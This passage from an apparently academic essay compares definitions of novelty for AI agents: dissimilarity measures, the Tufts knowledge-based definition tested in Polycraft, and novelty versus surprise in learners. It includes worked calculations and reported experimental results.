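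More recent work also leaves this choice open. In the 2025 formalism of Prijatelj and colleagues, the dissimilarity measure may distinguish every kind of state or ignore changes that don't matter to the task. They describe their space as sufficient for measuring novelty as long as it and the measure "capture the novelty of interest", so one must first decide which novelty is of interest.

### Exact change

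The most direct way to avoid choosing a measure is to ask only whether the rules of the environment have changed at all. If rooks start to move like bishops, the game counts as new, and we don't need to measure how much chess has changed.

This reply avoids the problem with scales. Let T be the old rule that gives the next state from a state and an action, and let T′ be the new one. If they differ, there is at least one state and action for which they give different next states. If we relabel the states so that no two share a label, those two next states will still have different labels, so the difference remains under every complete description.

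Counting any difference as new works well for games and simulations, whose rules someone has written down. It works badly for the physical world, where small differences are everywhere. The acceleration due to gravity is about 9.78 metres per second squared at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, so a robot travelling north from the equator would be in a new environment at every step. A tester therefore has to ignore small differences, which requires a threshold.

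Even an exact comparison shows only that two worlds differ. The kind of difference depends on how the worlds are described, as with the wind in Cart-Pole. The comparison also doesn't cover situations that are novel under unchanged rules, such as the rare capture in chess.

### Measures that nature favours

A second reply is that some properties matter more than others in nature. Being made of water supports many predictions, while being grue supports few, so a measure of difference should give more weight to properties that appear in laws or mark out *natural kinds*, groupings that exist even if no one finds them useful. Goodman's glasses offer some support for this reply, since a chemist would group the plain water with the dyed water, not with the acid, whether or not anyone was thirsty.

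This answers the ugly duckling theorem by giving a reason to reject equal weights, but it does not yield a single measure of similarity. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the C an octave above it or the D next to it. The D is closer in frequency, but the two Cs are the same note in different octaves. Both comparisons rest on real features of sound, and a piano tuner and a composer may need different ones. The weight of a bag, which matters to the pilot, is also a perfectly natural property.

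Measures based on physical dynamics have a more technical version of the same difficulty. Boult and colleagues designed their Cart-Pole measure partly to avoid depending on units, but it still adds squared differences in position, speed, angle and turning speed, which have different units.

Suppose one change alters the cart's next speed by 0.04 metres per second, and another alters the pole's turning speed by 0.02 radians per second. The squares are 0.0016 and 0.0004, so the first change is bigger. If we measure the turning speed in degrees per second instead, the second change is about 1.15, whose square is about 1.3, so it is much bigger than the first. Multiplying the turning speed in radians per second by the pole's length gives the speed of the pole's tip, which puts both changes in metres per second. But someone still has to decide that a metre per second at the tip matters as much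 as a metre per second at the cart.

The Cart-Pole measure relies on a reference agent, but a tester could do without one. Cart-Pole has only two actions, so the tester could try both in every state within the allowed limits and take the largest difference between the two worlds. However, that difference may occur in a state that no competent player ever reaches. Averaging over states instead would require weights, and a natural choice is how often an agent visits each state.

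### A public measure chosen for a task

According to the third reply, someone does choose the measure, but this doesn't make novelty depend on the agent under test. An airline can choose to classify bags by weight and set the limit at 23 kilograms, but whether a bag exceeds that limit is a fact that doesn't depend on the passenger's opinion. Similarly, a tester can publish a dissimilarity function and a threshold before a test begins and apply both to every agent.

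This reply is the most successful of the three. It follows Goodman in naming the respect in which situations differ, and two laboratories that apply it to the same state and record will reach the same verdict. Novelty then depends on the record and the evaluator's purpose, but not on what the agent knows.

The threshold may well decide whether a situation counts as new, though. In the simplified Cart-Pole calculation that ignores the pole, a sideways force *F* changes the cart's speed by 0.02*F* in one step, so the squared difference is 0.0004*F*². With a threshold of 0.001, any force above about 1.6 is a novelty, while with a threshold of 0.01 the force has to exceed 5. Two laboratories using these thresholds would disagree about a force of 3, and nothing about the cart shows which is right.

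Sometimes there is a natural threshold, where what is possible changes. Once the sideways force exceeds 10, the strength of the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does. This threshold depends on how hard the agent can push but not on what it knows. However, it is far too high for most tests, because a smaller force already harms an agent that doesn't adapt.

A measure of difference fixed in advance can also miss differences that turn out to matter. Boult and colleagues warn testers to be careful about defining beforehand what is relevant to a task, since a novel state may affect the task in ways nobody predicted. For example, an airline that compares bags only by weight would not notice anything new about a bag whose contents are about to catch fire.

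## Novelty as what an agent cannot infer from its knowledge

A published measure of difference gives the same result for a situation regardless of what the tested agent knows. Researchers at Tufts University instead count something as novel for an agent only if the agent cannot infer it from its own knowledge. They have developed this position in a series of papers about agents that play a crafting game.

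### Remembering and working out

Muhammad and colleagues distinguish four cases:

1. The agent has met the thing and remembers it. The thing is not novel.
2. The agent has never met the thing but has derived it from what it knows. The thing will not be novel when the agent meets it.
3. The agent could derive the thing if it reasoned for long enough, but cannot do so in practice. The thing is novel for practical purposes.
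4. The agent cannot derive the thing with the abilities it has. The thing is novel.

For the second case, suppose an agent knows that logs make planks and planks make sticks, but its experience record contains no sticks. Its first stick is still not novel for it, because it can describe a stick before it holds one.

The third case makes novelty depend on computing power. If the same program runs on a faster computer, it can derive more in the time available, so fewer things are novel for it.

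### The condition in symbols

Goel and colleagues turn the definition into a formula. The agent has a store of knowledge, K, with two parts. One is a list of facts and rules in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The other consists of neural network weights. The symbol ⊢ stands for the agent's ability to infer, so K ⊢ ν means that the agent can derive ν from K. A representation ν of some aspect of the environment is a novelty for the agent if

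K ⊬ ν

For example, suppose K contains the rule "every tree yields rubber" and the fact "b is a tree". The agent can derive that b yields rubber. But if b is a birch, and birches in this world yield no rubber, the agent cannot derive the statement "b yields no rubber", so that statement is novel to the agent. Once the agent adds the statement to K (and drops the faulty rule), it can derive the statement, which is then no longer novel.

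The formula doesn't need to mention experience, because K includes what the agent remembers, and an agent can trivially derive whatever K contains. But the definition in words also requires that the agent has not experienced the thing, so something the agent met and forgot is novel under the formula but not under that definition. Muhammad and colleagues avoid this problem by taking "has not experienced" to mean "cannot recall".

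*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, departs further from the idea. It defines novelty in words much as the others do, but its formula only requires that the new entities, states and actions be missing from the agent's lists of known ones. An entity missing from the list would count as novel even if the agent could easily work out what it was.

### The pogo-stick task and four types of novelty

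The Tufts agents play Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft. In the 2021 version, the agent is in a walled area with trees and a crafting table. It breaks trees into logs, makes planks from logs and sticks from planks, and combines planks and sticks into a tree tap. It places the tap next to a tree to collect rubber, then makes a pogo stick from rubber, planks and sticks. Materials are limited, so an agent that wastes them may be unable to finish the pogo stick. The 2024 version adds side rooms, diamonds, platinum, a locked safe, two traders and a rival that competes for the same materials.

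The agent works out a plan from descriptions of its actions, which state what must hold before each action and what the action brings about. Goel and colleagues classify novelties by how they affect this planning:

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | No plan that the agent can derive from K works, but a plan that it could derive from K and ν together would work | The traders are in a side room, so the agent has no trades to plan with until it finds them |
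| Obstructive | One of the agent's actions fails when the agent carries it out | Trees no longer break unless the agent is holding a tool |
| Beneficial | With ν, the agent can derive a plan shorter than any working plan it could derive before | A new character, the supplier, gives away pogo sticks |
| Nuisance | For every working plan that the agent can derive with ν, it already had one at least as short | The supplier sells pogo sticks for the same materials that making one would take |

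"Prohibitive" is a slightly misleading name. In the formal definition, ν is what the agent needs to know to succeed, such as where the traders are, and the agent is stuck without it.

The types can overlap. In one test the supplier gives away pogo sticks, but the agent can no longer make one itself. Goel and colleagues call this a beneficial novelty because getting one from the supplier takes fewer steps than usual. But it is also prohibitive, because no plan based on the agent's old knowledge still works.

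The definitions also misclassify the worst case, a change that destroys every way of getting a pogo stick. The change isn't prohibitive, because knowing about it wouldn't help. Read literally, the definitions make it a nuisance, because the nuisance condition must hold for every working plan and there are none left to violate it. That can't be the intention, since Goel and colleagues describe nuisance novelties as ones that don't obstruct the task.

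All four types are relative to an agent and a task. For an agent that already knows the side rooms and the trades offered there, moving the traders creates no prohibitive novelty.

### Other agent-relative definitions

Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, also call novelty "an agent-specific concept", because an object may be novel to one agent, given its partial knowledge of the world, but not to another. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests. It knows John and greets him by name. When David, a stranger, arrives, it asks his name and takes pictures to learn to recognise him, so he is no longer novel to the robot the next time they meet.

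In their formal version, the agent's knowledge is its training data, sorted into classes such as one class per guest. The agent converts an input into an internal representation, and a function scores how much that representation differs from each class. The lowest score is the input's degree of novelty, and the input is novel if that score reaches a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.6, a face that scores 0.9 against John and 0.7 against Maria is novel, because its degree of novelty is 0.7.

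This is closer to the history view than the Tufts definition is, because it compares the input with past examples and leaves out what the agent could infer. But the comparison also depends on the agent's internal representation. Two robots trained on the same pictures could classify David differently if one represented faces more coarsely.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish novelty from failure to classify. An agent whose "animal" class contains only dogs and chickens may put its first tiger in that class, but the tiger is still novel.

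*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), another Tufts paper, defines a stimulus as novel to an agent if it differs considerably from the agent's model, in a way that suggests the model needs revising. A rare event that the model already allows for is only an outlier. The paper introduces a collection of images from the pogo-stick game for training and testing novelty detectors. The training images include fences in normal scenes, whereas Muhammad and colleagues had used a fence as a novelty in the same game, for an agent that had not seen one before.

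### What the arguments establish

Muhammad and colleagues argue that novelty is not a property of things in the world, since things don't have labels that say "novel". The premise is true but gives the conclusion little support, because a rock has no label stating its mass either, and mass is still a property of the rock.

A better argument is that a mass spectrometer can be novel to a patient but not to a doctor, which shows that novelty is relative to the agent.

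But this doesn't show that the relation is to the agent's *knowledge*. The doctor knows more about mass spectrometers than the patient, but has also seen more of them, so the history view explains the difference equally well. To separate the two views, we need agents with the same experience but different knowledge. Suppose two agents have handled the same logs and planks, but only one can work out that planks can be made into sticks. On the knowledge view, the first stick is novel only to the agent that can't. A defender of the history view can reply that it is novel to both, and that one was better prepared for it.

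Both views have their facts right. The knowledge view has the advantage of showing which agent still has something to learn, while the history view makes it easier to criticise an agent for not recognising something it has already met.

### Forgetting

Muhammad and colleagues accept that an agent that keeps forgetting a thing will keep finding it novel, even if an observer expects the agent to know it after one encounter.

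Their own agent is designed to forget some of what it learns. It stores knowledge at three levels: universal facts, facts that it keeps between attempts at the same task, and working facts, which it erases when an attempt ends. If it discovers a new kind of axe and records it only as a working fact, the axe will be novel again in the next attempt. The designers therefore partly decide what can be novel to the agent more than once.

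If the hotel robot's memory fails overnight, it has to learn David's face again, even though they have met. The knowledge view makes comparing agents awkward. Other things being equal, an agent with a worse memory meets more novelty, and one that retained nothing would meet the most.

### What an agent could infer but hasn't

An agent that knows arithmetic may never have multiplied 7,919 by 6,841. The answer, 54,173,879, follows from what it knows, so it isn't novel under the formula. But the four cases describe only things the agent has derived or couldn't derive in practice, so they don't cover an answer it could work out quickly but hasn't.

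The formula also conflicts with the third case if ⊢ means derivable in principle. Anything the agent could derive after a million years of reasoning would then count as known. If ⊢ means what the agent's actual program can derive, the definition needs a limit on how long the program may run.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from given premises in first-order logic. A systematic search will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. A tester therefore cannot, in general, confirm that K ⊬ ν. This matters less in a game with a short, fixed list of objects, where a program can check every possibility.

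The obvious remedy is to call a thing novel if the agent can't derive it within a set number of steps. In many tasks, the time before the agent has to act sets a natural limit. In other tasks, someone has to choose the limit, much as users of a dissimilarity measure have to choose a threshold.

### Facts that nobody would call novelties

Each pogo-stick game starts with a random arrangement of trees. The agent can't derive that there will be a tree in row 4, column 7, so under the formula that fact is a novelty. So are the position of every other tree and the distance between any two trees. No agent can derive certain trivial facts, such as whether the number of grains in a particular sandpit is odd. Someone who counted the grains would learn a fact that was novel for her in this sense, but the sandpit would be no more interesting.

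Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find many trivial novelties, such as different arrangements of trees. Their agent handles novelties only when it needs to, which is sensible for an agent with a task but does not narrow the definition.

When Muhammad and colleagues' agent finds a tree of a known type in an unexpected place, it just updates its list of facts. If it observes an unknown material, or a result that contradicts a specific prediction, it looks for new properties or new effects of its actions. This suggests a narrower definition, in which a thing is novel if the agent's knowledge rules it out or has no terms for it. The tree in row 4 would not be novel, because the agent's knowledge allows trees there, but the first fence the agent saw would be.

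However, under the narrower definition, an agent with no expectations about some part of its world meets fewer novelties than a better-informed agent, because events there have no expectations to contradict.

### What the agent cannot represent

In a footnote, Goel and colleagues call the agent's set of representations, whether logical or neural, a "hard limit" on the novelties it can capture. They do not consider agents that could extend that set.

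The footnote affects the definition as well as the agent's abilities. The formula applies to a representation ν, which must be a statement in the agent's language or something like an image. If the game acquires sounds that the agent cannot register, there is no ν to test, so under this formula the sounds aren't novelties for the agent. Yet Goel and colleagues list sounds among the novelties that their agent cannot detect. The sounds do fall under Muhammad and colleagues' fourth case, since the agent cannot derive them with its abilities.

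We could let someone with a richer language, such as the tester, supply ν. The sounds would then be novel, but so would the radio waves that have always passed through the agent's surroundings. They would stay novel forever, because the agent could never add them to K. "Novel" would mean that the agent's language can't express something, whether or not it is new.

The limit may be less strict in practice than it sounds. In one *RAPid-Learn* experiment, the agent had to get rubber from a new kind of tree by standing one block away and placing a tap in front of it. The agent learned to do this by trial and error, although its planning language could not express standing one block away from a tree. Learning took about 28,500 steps on average, after which the agent succeeded in 95 per cent of games. Two comparison programs, which had trained beforehand on the ordinary game, never learned to do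 it. But Goel and colleagues had given the agent's sensor a channel for every kind of entity that could occur, so they had apparently left room for the new tree.

### Tests with concealed changes

Muhammad and colleagues first tested their agent themselves. In one test, a fence appeared around the crafting table after the agent had gathered its materials. The agent had expected empty spaces there, so it reported a novelty. It assumed it could break the fence, as it assumed of any material not marked unbreakable, and finished the task.

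Another version of the agent was given the false belief that a fence would appear as soon as it collected rubber. When no fence appeared in the ordinary game, this agent also reported a novelty. On a change-based view nothing was novel, because the environment had not changed. Over 50 trials in the ordinary game, the misinformed agent averaged 96.0 steps, compared with 87.7 for the agent with correct beliefs.

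An independent team at the University of Texas at Dallas then tested the agent on 180 changes to Polycraft. The Tufts researchers did not know the changes in advance, and the testers did not know how the agent worked. In each trial, the agent played 1,000 games, and the change took effect from a random point onwards. Some changes introduced a new class of object, such as a wooden axe, and others altered a property of a familiar one. The difficulty depended on how hard the novelty was to use. For example, an axe might be in the agent's possession, on the ground, or available only as a recipe.

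| Change | Novelties detected | Tasks completed despite the change |
|---|---|---|
| New class, easy | 98.4% | 91% |
| New class, medium | 100% | 86% |
| New class, hard | 89.8% | 77% |
| Altered property, easy | 68.1% | 85% |
| Altered property, medium | 64.0% | 76% |
| Altered property, hard | 65.3% | 76% |

Overall, the agent detected 84.5 per cent of the novelties and never raised a false alarm. The paper also gives an overall completion rate of 56 per cent, which cannot be right if it summarises the same trials, because the individual rates all fall between 76 and 91 per cent.

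Goel and colleagues' later, larger evaluation used 288 novelties. The developers knew 216 of them by the time they finished the agent, and a separate team concealed the other 72. Each novelty appeared in three runs of 50 games, after 5 to 20 ordinary ones. The basic agent used logical inference and fixed strategies for exploring. Other versions added a neural model of how the other characters behave, a component that learns new routines by trial and error, or both. A detection counted as correct if the agent reported a novelty after the change and not before.

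| Agent | Correct detection: known / concealed | Goal achieved: known / concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.8% / 79.9% | 67.7% / 57.1% |
| With behaviour model | 84.6% / 89.5% | 67.0% / 57.2% |
| With learner | 85.9% / 81.0% | 69.0% / 61.3% |
| With both | 88.1% / 89.6% | 65.0% / 54.7% |

Every version did worse at the task when the developers had not known about the novelty, but the concealed changes may simply have been harder. The concealed set contained only changes to the environment, goals and events, while the known set covered other categories. The basic agent achieved its goal in only 41.1 per cent of games with environment changes and 48.8 per cent with event changes, compared with 82.9 per cent with new objects. Goel and colleagues also ran each version only once because of the computing required, so small differences between versions mean little.

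The version with both additions detected novelty best overall but performed worst at the task. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner's experiments changed how the other characters behaved, the behaviour model flagged this as novel, and the agent then wasted time investigating a change it had caused.

Some successes were lucky. In one test, collecting rubber from a tap stopped working, and the agent had to break the tap to get it. To save time, the designers had limited the agent's search for alternative actions, so it never tried breaking the tap for rubber. It succeeded only when the rival happened to chop down the tree holding the tap. The agent then broke the tap to move it, and rubber appeared.

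### Underivable and undetected

An agent may not notice that there is something it can't derive. The basic agent in the later evaluation detected changes to other characters' actions in only 61.1 per cent of runs, but achieved its goal in 94.4 per cent of games with such changes. When relations between things changed, such as traders appearing in new places, it detected the change in 96.3 per cent of runs but achieved its goal in only 48.4 per cent of games. In one case the rival began to mine diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The basic agent didn't notice, but it did well because its planner happened to put diamonds first too.

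In the independent test of the 2021 agent, the testers changed the material of the boundary walls, and the agent reported nothing. Muhammad and colleagues explain that it had no expectations about the walls and didn't keep track of them. It couldn't derive the new material, so the new walls were novel to it under the Tufts condition. But it couldn't have derived the old material either, so by the same reasoning the old walls had been novel since the first game. The testers counted the new walls as a missed novelty because the walls had changed, and the Tufts condition doesn't mention change.

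The narrower definition requires a contradiction or a missing term, so the new walls would not be novel if the agent had a term for their material. Missing them would then not count as a mistake, even though any child playing the game would see the change.

An agent may also confidently mistake something unknown for something known. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, the materials for the pogo stick were spread among several identical chests. The agent opened one, found rubber, and inferred that opening any chest yields rubber. It then couldn't find a plan and gave up. The contents of the other chests were novel to it because it could not derive them, but it had concluded that there was nothing left to discover.

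This resembles what Boult and colleagues call an *ignored* novelty, but their framework and the Tufts definition from Muhammad and colleagues can disagree about whether what the agent missed was novel. Suppose the hotel robot calls David "John". If David has never stayed at the hotel and looks sufficiently unlike every earlier guest, he is an ignored novelty. If he stayed last year and the robot has since lost its memory of him, he is still in the experience record, so he is not a world novelty, but he is novel again under the Tufts definition.

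Under Liu and colleagues' definition, David may not be novel in either case. The score depends on the robot's own representation, and it stays below the threshold if that representation places David's face close enough to John's. Although the robot is then wrong about who David is, it can't be wrong about whether he is novel.

The Tufts formula allows either answer, depending on where ν comes from. If ν is the robot's own representation, "this is John", the robot can derive it and nothing is novel. If ν is the true statement, "this is David", the robot can't derive it, so David is novel to the robot even though it doesn't suspect this. Muhammad and colleagues need the true statement for an agent to be able to overlook a novelty, and that statement has to come from someone else who knows who David is.

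## Novelty and surprise in a learner

The hotel robot that mistakes David for John carries on as usual, because it thinks a guest it knows has walked in, which is normal. It might also react strongly when nobody new is there. If John checks out in the morning and is back at the desk an hour later, the robot may be surprised, although it knows his face well. Researchers who study learning in animals, people and machines call a thing *novel* if it is unfamiliar and *surprising* if it is unexpected.

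Many studies use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably, but Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) that the two depend on different processes. Detecting novelty requires a learner to search its memory in some way for something like what it observes, while detecting surprise requires it to compare the observation with a prediction.

### Memory and prediction

A driver who thinks she has just unlocked her car is surprised to find the door locked. Locked doors aren't novel to her, but she expected this one to open. Barto and colleagues also cite a study by Huron of why audiences laugh at the comic composer Peter Schickele. In one piece, Schickele plays a famous Beethoven theme but replaces its ending with a banal one. Beethoven's continuation is very rare in Western music (its probability is below 0.007), while listeners have heard endings like Schickele's all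 their lives. They laugh because they know the symphony and expected the rare ending.

A later review, Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, turns the distinction into a rule. Whether something is surprising depends on the *cue*, the information a learner uses to predict what comes next. Whether it is novel does not depend on the cue. The review illustrates this with a stream of shapes in which red squares and red circles alternate:

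| Event | Unfamiliar? | Unexpected? |
|---|---|---|
| A red circle appears in its turn | No | No |
| A blue triangle appears for the first time | Yes | Yes |
| A red circle appears where a square was due | No | Yes |
| The stream has switched to alternating blue squares and blue triangles, and the triangle appears for the second time | Fairly | No |

Barto and colleagues suggest that surprise may always accompany novelty. If a learner is always predicting something, then when it meets a novel thing it must have predicted something else, and that prediction fails. However, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give an example that seems to show novelty without surprise. If you know that your flatmate has sent the fridge away for repair, the kitchen without a fridge is a new sight, but it doesn't surprise you.

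Barto and colleagues and the Tufts group disagree partly because they make different assumptions about inference. Barto and colleagues assume that nobody could have predicted the novel item, but you could have worked out what the kitchen would look like. The Tufts group's definition excludes whatever an agent can infer, so the empty space in the kitchen is not novel for you. The knowledge view therefore brings novelty closer to surprise than the history view does.

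### Counting how often something has occurred

Most researchers who model novelty count past encounters. Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues divide the measures into three groups. In the strictest group, only the first encounter with a thing is novel. In another, novelty falls with every encounter. In the third, novelty depends on the thing's frequency, meaning its share of everything the learner has observed.

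Xu and colleagues use a frequency measure. Their experiment had 11 *states*, each of which was an image on a screen. If a person has met state *s* on C(*s*) of the *t* steps so far, its novelty is

N(*s*) = −log *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) = (C(*s*) + 1) / (*t* + 11)

The formula adds 1 and 11 because each person had seen every image once before starting. With logarithms to base 2, a state visited 5 times in 5 steps has *p* = 6/16 and a novelty of about 1.4 bits. If the person then spends 495 steps elsewhere, *p* falls to 6/511 and the novelty rises to about 6.4 bits, even though the person hasn't forgotten the state.

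Barto and colleagues had already argued that a low estimated probability is not the same as novelty. Something that happened to you once, unlike anything else in your life, is unlikely to happen again, but you would recognise it at once if it did. They also point out that a learner can assign a probability only to things it can represent. Xu and colleagues' formula covers only 11 states, so it has no place for a twelfth image. Xu and colleagues accept that their measure could equally be called "relative novelty" or "rareness", and "rareness" seems more accurate.

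Barto and colleagues also report a distinction by the psychologist D. E. Berlyne, who wrote about curiosity in 1960. In his terms, a stimulus is *absolutely* novel if some of its features are new to the individual, and *relatively* novel if familiar features occur in a new combination or arrangement. Both depend on somebody's experience, so "absolute" doesn't mean that the novelty belongs to the stimulus. (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues use "absolute novelty" differently, for anything the learner has never observed.)

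Berlyne thought that any new stimulus must resemble many things an adult has already met, and he extended this to adult dogs, cats and rats. A strange nonsense figure still consists of lines, angles and curves, and a man taller than any you have seen still fits on a familiar scale of height. If he was right, nearly all novelty for adults is relative. Barto and colleagues note that young children must differ because they still have to acquire the scales, and consider this a key issue for designers of artificial agents.

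### Two measures of surprise

*Shannon surprise*, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a learner gave to what it then observed:

Shannon surprise = −log₂ P(observation | context)

An observation carries 1 bit of surprise if the learner gave it a probability of one half, and 2 bits if the probability was one quarter.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed a different quantity, *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far an observation changes the learner's beliefs. The learner starts with a probability P(M) for each model M of how its world might work. When it receives data D, it uses Bayes' theorem to revise these to P(M | D). The surprise is the relative entropy between the new beliefs and the old ones:

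Bayesian surprise = sum over M of P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

For example, suppose Ann and Ben watch the same coin toss, and the coin lands tails. Ann had thought the coin was equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. Ben was certain it was fair.

1. Ann gave tails a probability of ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼, so her Shannon surprise is 2 bits. Ben gave it ½, so his is 1 bit.
2. A two-headed coin can't land tails, so Ann's probability that the coin is fair rises from ½ to 1. Ben's stays at 1.
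3. Ann's Bayesian surprise is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The two-headed model now has a probability of zero and adds nothing. Ben's is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0 bits.

| | Shannon surprise at tails | Bayesian surprise at tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (equal odds on a fair and a two-headed coin) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Ben (certain the coin is fair) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Ann and Ben saw the same event, and presumably each has seen coins land tails many times, so it isn't novel to either of them. The difference lies in what they believed beforehand. Ben's case also shows that a learner can give an event a moderately low probability and still learn nothing from it.

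Each frame of television static is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its Shannon surprise is very high, but a viewer soon stops learning from it and the Bayesian surprise disappears. In Itti and Baldi's example, a learner has two models, both of which make an observation improbable. If each gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, the Shannon surprise is 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the observation doesn't favour either model.

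Suppose a third observer, Cara, was certain that the coin had two heads. She gave tails a probability of zero, so her Shannon surprise at tails is infinite, and she can't use Bayes' theorem to update her beliefs because she would have to divide by zero. Bayesian surprise measures a shift among the models a learner has already considered, so it doesn't cover the discovery that all of them are wrong. Prijatelj and colleagues treat that discovery as the detection of novelty.

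Surprise has many other definitions. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 and group them by whether they measure a failed prediction, the probability that the environment has changed, a failed prediction adjusted for the learner's confidence, or the change in belief. They calculate each one from the learner's own model of its environment, without assuming that this model is correct.

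### Swapping two familiar images

Xu and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether people respond to novelty and surprise separately. Fourteen people joined and two quit, leaving 12. Each saw an image on a screen with four grey disks below it, and clicked a disk to move to another image. There were ten such images and a goal image. In seven of the ten, one disk led towards the goal, two led to a "trap", and one left the person where they were. In the other three, which were the traps, one disk led back to the start of the path and three led to a trap.

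The researchers showed everyone all the images beforehand and told them to find the shortest path to the goal, but did not tell them how the images were connected. Each person found the goal ten times. After the fifth time, the researchers swapped the images of states 3 and 7 with each other without telling anyone.

On the first search, people needed 118 clicks on average (range 34 to 214), while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. On the next four searches they needed fewer than 20. The first search after the swap took 68 clicks on average, many more than just before the swap but significantly fewer than on the very first search. People kept choosing the right disks in the unchanged states and quickly found the new right ones in the others.

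A simplified calculation shows how the swap affects surprise. Suppose somebody has clicked the correct disk in state 2 five times and seen image 3 each time. Xu and colleagues estimate the probability of each next image from such counts, after adding a small constant to the count for each of the 11 images. If the constant is 0.1, image 3 has a probability of 5.1/6.1, or about 84 per cent, and image 7 has a probability of 0.1/6.1, or about 1.6 per cent. When image 7 appears after the swap, its Shannon surprise is about 5.9 bits, compared with under 0.3 bits if image 3 had appeared.

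If the person has seen Image 7 ten times in 150 steps, one more sighting lowers its novelty only slightly, from about 3.9 bits to about 3.8.

The researchers used a related measure, Bayes Factor surprise. It divides the probability of the observation if the environment has just changed and old experience no longer applies by its probability under the person's current model. In the example, the ratio is (1/11) ÷ (1/61), or about 5.5, so seeing image 7 is evidence of a change. In this experiment, the measure always rises and falls with Shannon surprise.

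### What the behaviour showed

Xu and colleagues then wrote a learning program in which novelty acts as an internal reward and surprise raises the rate of learning. It explained people's choices better than 12 alternatives, one of which clicked at random. It predicted 51 per cent of clicks on the first search and 56 per cent on the first search after the swap, where chance would give 25 per cent. On the first search, programs that sought novelty did better than those that explored at random or sought uncertain outcomes. After the swap, programs that learned faster when surprised did better than similar ones with a constant learning rate. When the best program was fitted to the data, its learning rate was more than eight times as high for highly surprising events as for unsurprising ones.

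Electrical recordings from ten of the participants supported the same conclusion. Brain activity correlated with novelty from about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, and with surprise at about 300 milliseconds.

The sample was small, and a comparison of this kind can only rank the programs that somebody has written. Xu and colleagues partly addressed the sample size by checking that 12 simulated participants were enough for their method to identify the program that had generated the data. That check doesn't show that other people would behave the same way in other tasks. Everyone had also seen all the images beforehand, so the experiment is evidence that people seek out things they have rarely seen, but it doesn't show how they treat things they have never seen.

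A larger experiment supports the part about exploration. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, analysed 57 people in a maze of 61 images, 50 of which belonged to a region where most clicks led to a random image. Three goals were worth different amounts of money, and people who had found the least valuable one kept searching at the same rate over the next four rounds, spending much of that time in the random region. An ideal learner that sought Bayesian surprise or similar gains in information would have lost interest in that region, as it would in television static. A learner that seeks novelty (rarity) or surprise (improbable events) would keep returning, but novelty-seeking fitted people's choices better.

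Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Homann and others that found cells in the visual cortex of mice that respond strongly to new images but not to familiar images that break a predictable pattern. Barto and colleagues suspect that dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, responds to surprise rather than novelty. Some researchers call its responses to sudden lights and tones "novelty" responses, but these typically persist after many presentations. They also appear to underlie learning in which an animal presses a bar to switch on a light, and switching a light off works about as well as a reward as switching one on. Unexpectedness explains this better than novelty, since no new stimulus appears when a light goes out.

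Barto and colleagues caution that whether a reaction is to novelty or to surprise depends on the mechanism that produces it. In all such work, then, behaviour alone may not show which it is while that mechanism is incompletely known.

### A changed world without a new state

Both sides of the dispute over novelty can cite the swap as support. On the environment-based view, the swap is a novelty because the map changed, although every image in it was familiar.

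Participants' expectations, though, could fail only because of what they had already experienced. Somebody who joined at the sixth search would have seen the same map but had no reason to find image 7 odd after image 2. A participant whom the researchers had told about the swap would have seen the same change with much less surprise.

Under the history view, whether something was new depends on what someone chooses to record. If the record lists only images, nothing was new. If each entry also includes the hidden layout, as world states in Cart-Pole include gravity, the first moment after the swap was new. If the record lists transitions, a person's first move from image 2 to image 7 was new. In Berlyne's terms, this last case is relative novelty, because familiar images appeared in a new order.

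Barto and colleagues would call this surprise rather than novelty, because the earlier images set up an expectation that the next one violated. They concede that it could be a mixture of both. If a brain stores a group of items as one compound memory, it may search memory for the new group, fail to find it, and register real novelty.

Xu and colleagues argue that surprise is not just the novelty of transitions, partly because the two change at different speeds. Their measure of novelty uses the full count of past encounters, while a highly surprising event almost resets the counts used to calculate surprise. An expected transition can therefore become surprising at once, but a frequently encountered state becomes novel again only after a long absence.

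On the knowledge view, the swap was novel to the participants because they couldn't have inferred the new connections from what they knew. Novelty in this sense and surprise both depend on what the participants know, but novelty also depends on the actual layout, and surprise on what they happen to observe. Surprise is therefore an unreliable sign of change. Ann got 2 bits of surprise from a coin that had not changed, and the Tufts agent with a false belief about a fence reported a novelty in an ordinary game.

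### Violated assumptions

SAIL-ON defines novelty as whatever violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, but this describes surprise more closely than novelty. The definition fits the swap well, although no state was new, and fits David's arrival at the hotel poorly. If a robot's model includes strangers arriving every day, his arrival violates none of its assumptions. Liu and colleagues, who treat novelty as agent-specific, still count him as novel. They define surprise separately, as the occurrence of something very improbable in its context, and point out that something the agent has seen before can be surprising without being novel.

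The definition of novelty doesn't match surprise exactly, because it also covers an agent's unstated assumptions, such as the 64 squares built into a chess program. The program's model can't represent a larger board, so neither Shannon nor Bayesian surprise is defined for one.

There is a good case for building a research programme around violated assumptions, whatever they are called. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, failed expectations explained why people relearned quickly after the swap, and SAIL-ON aimed for this kind of adaptation in its agents. But if "novelty" means violated assumptions, the word covers familiar things in unexpected places and leaves out unfamiliar things that an agent was ready for.

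## Choosing a change that is new to the system under test

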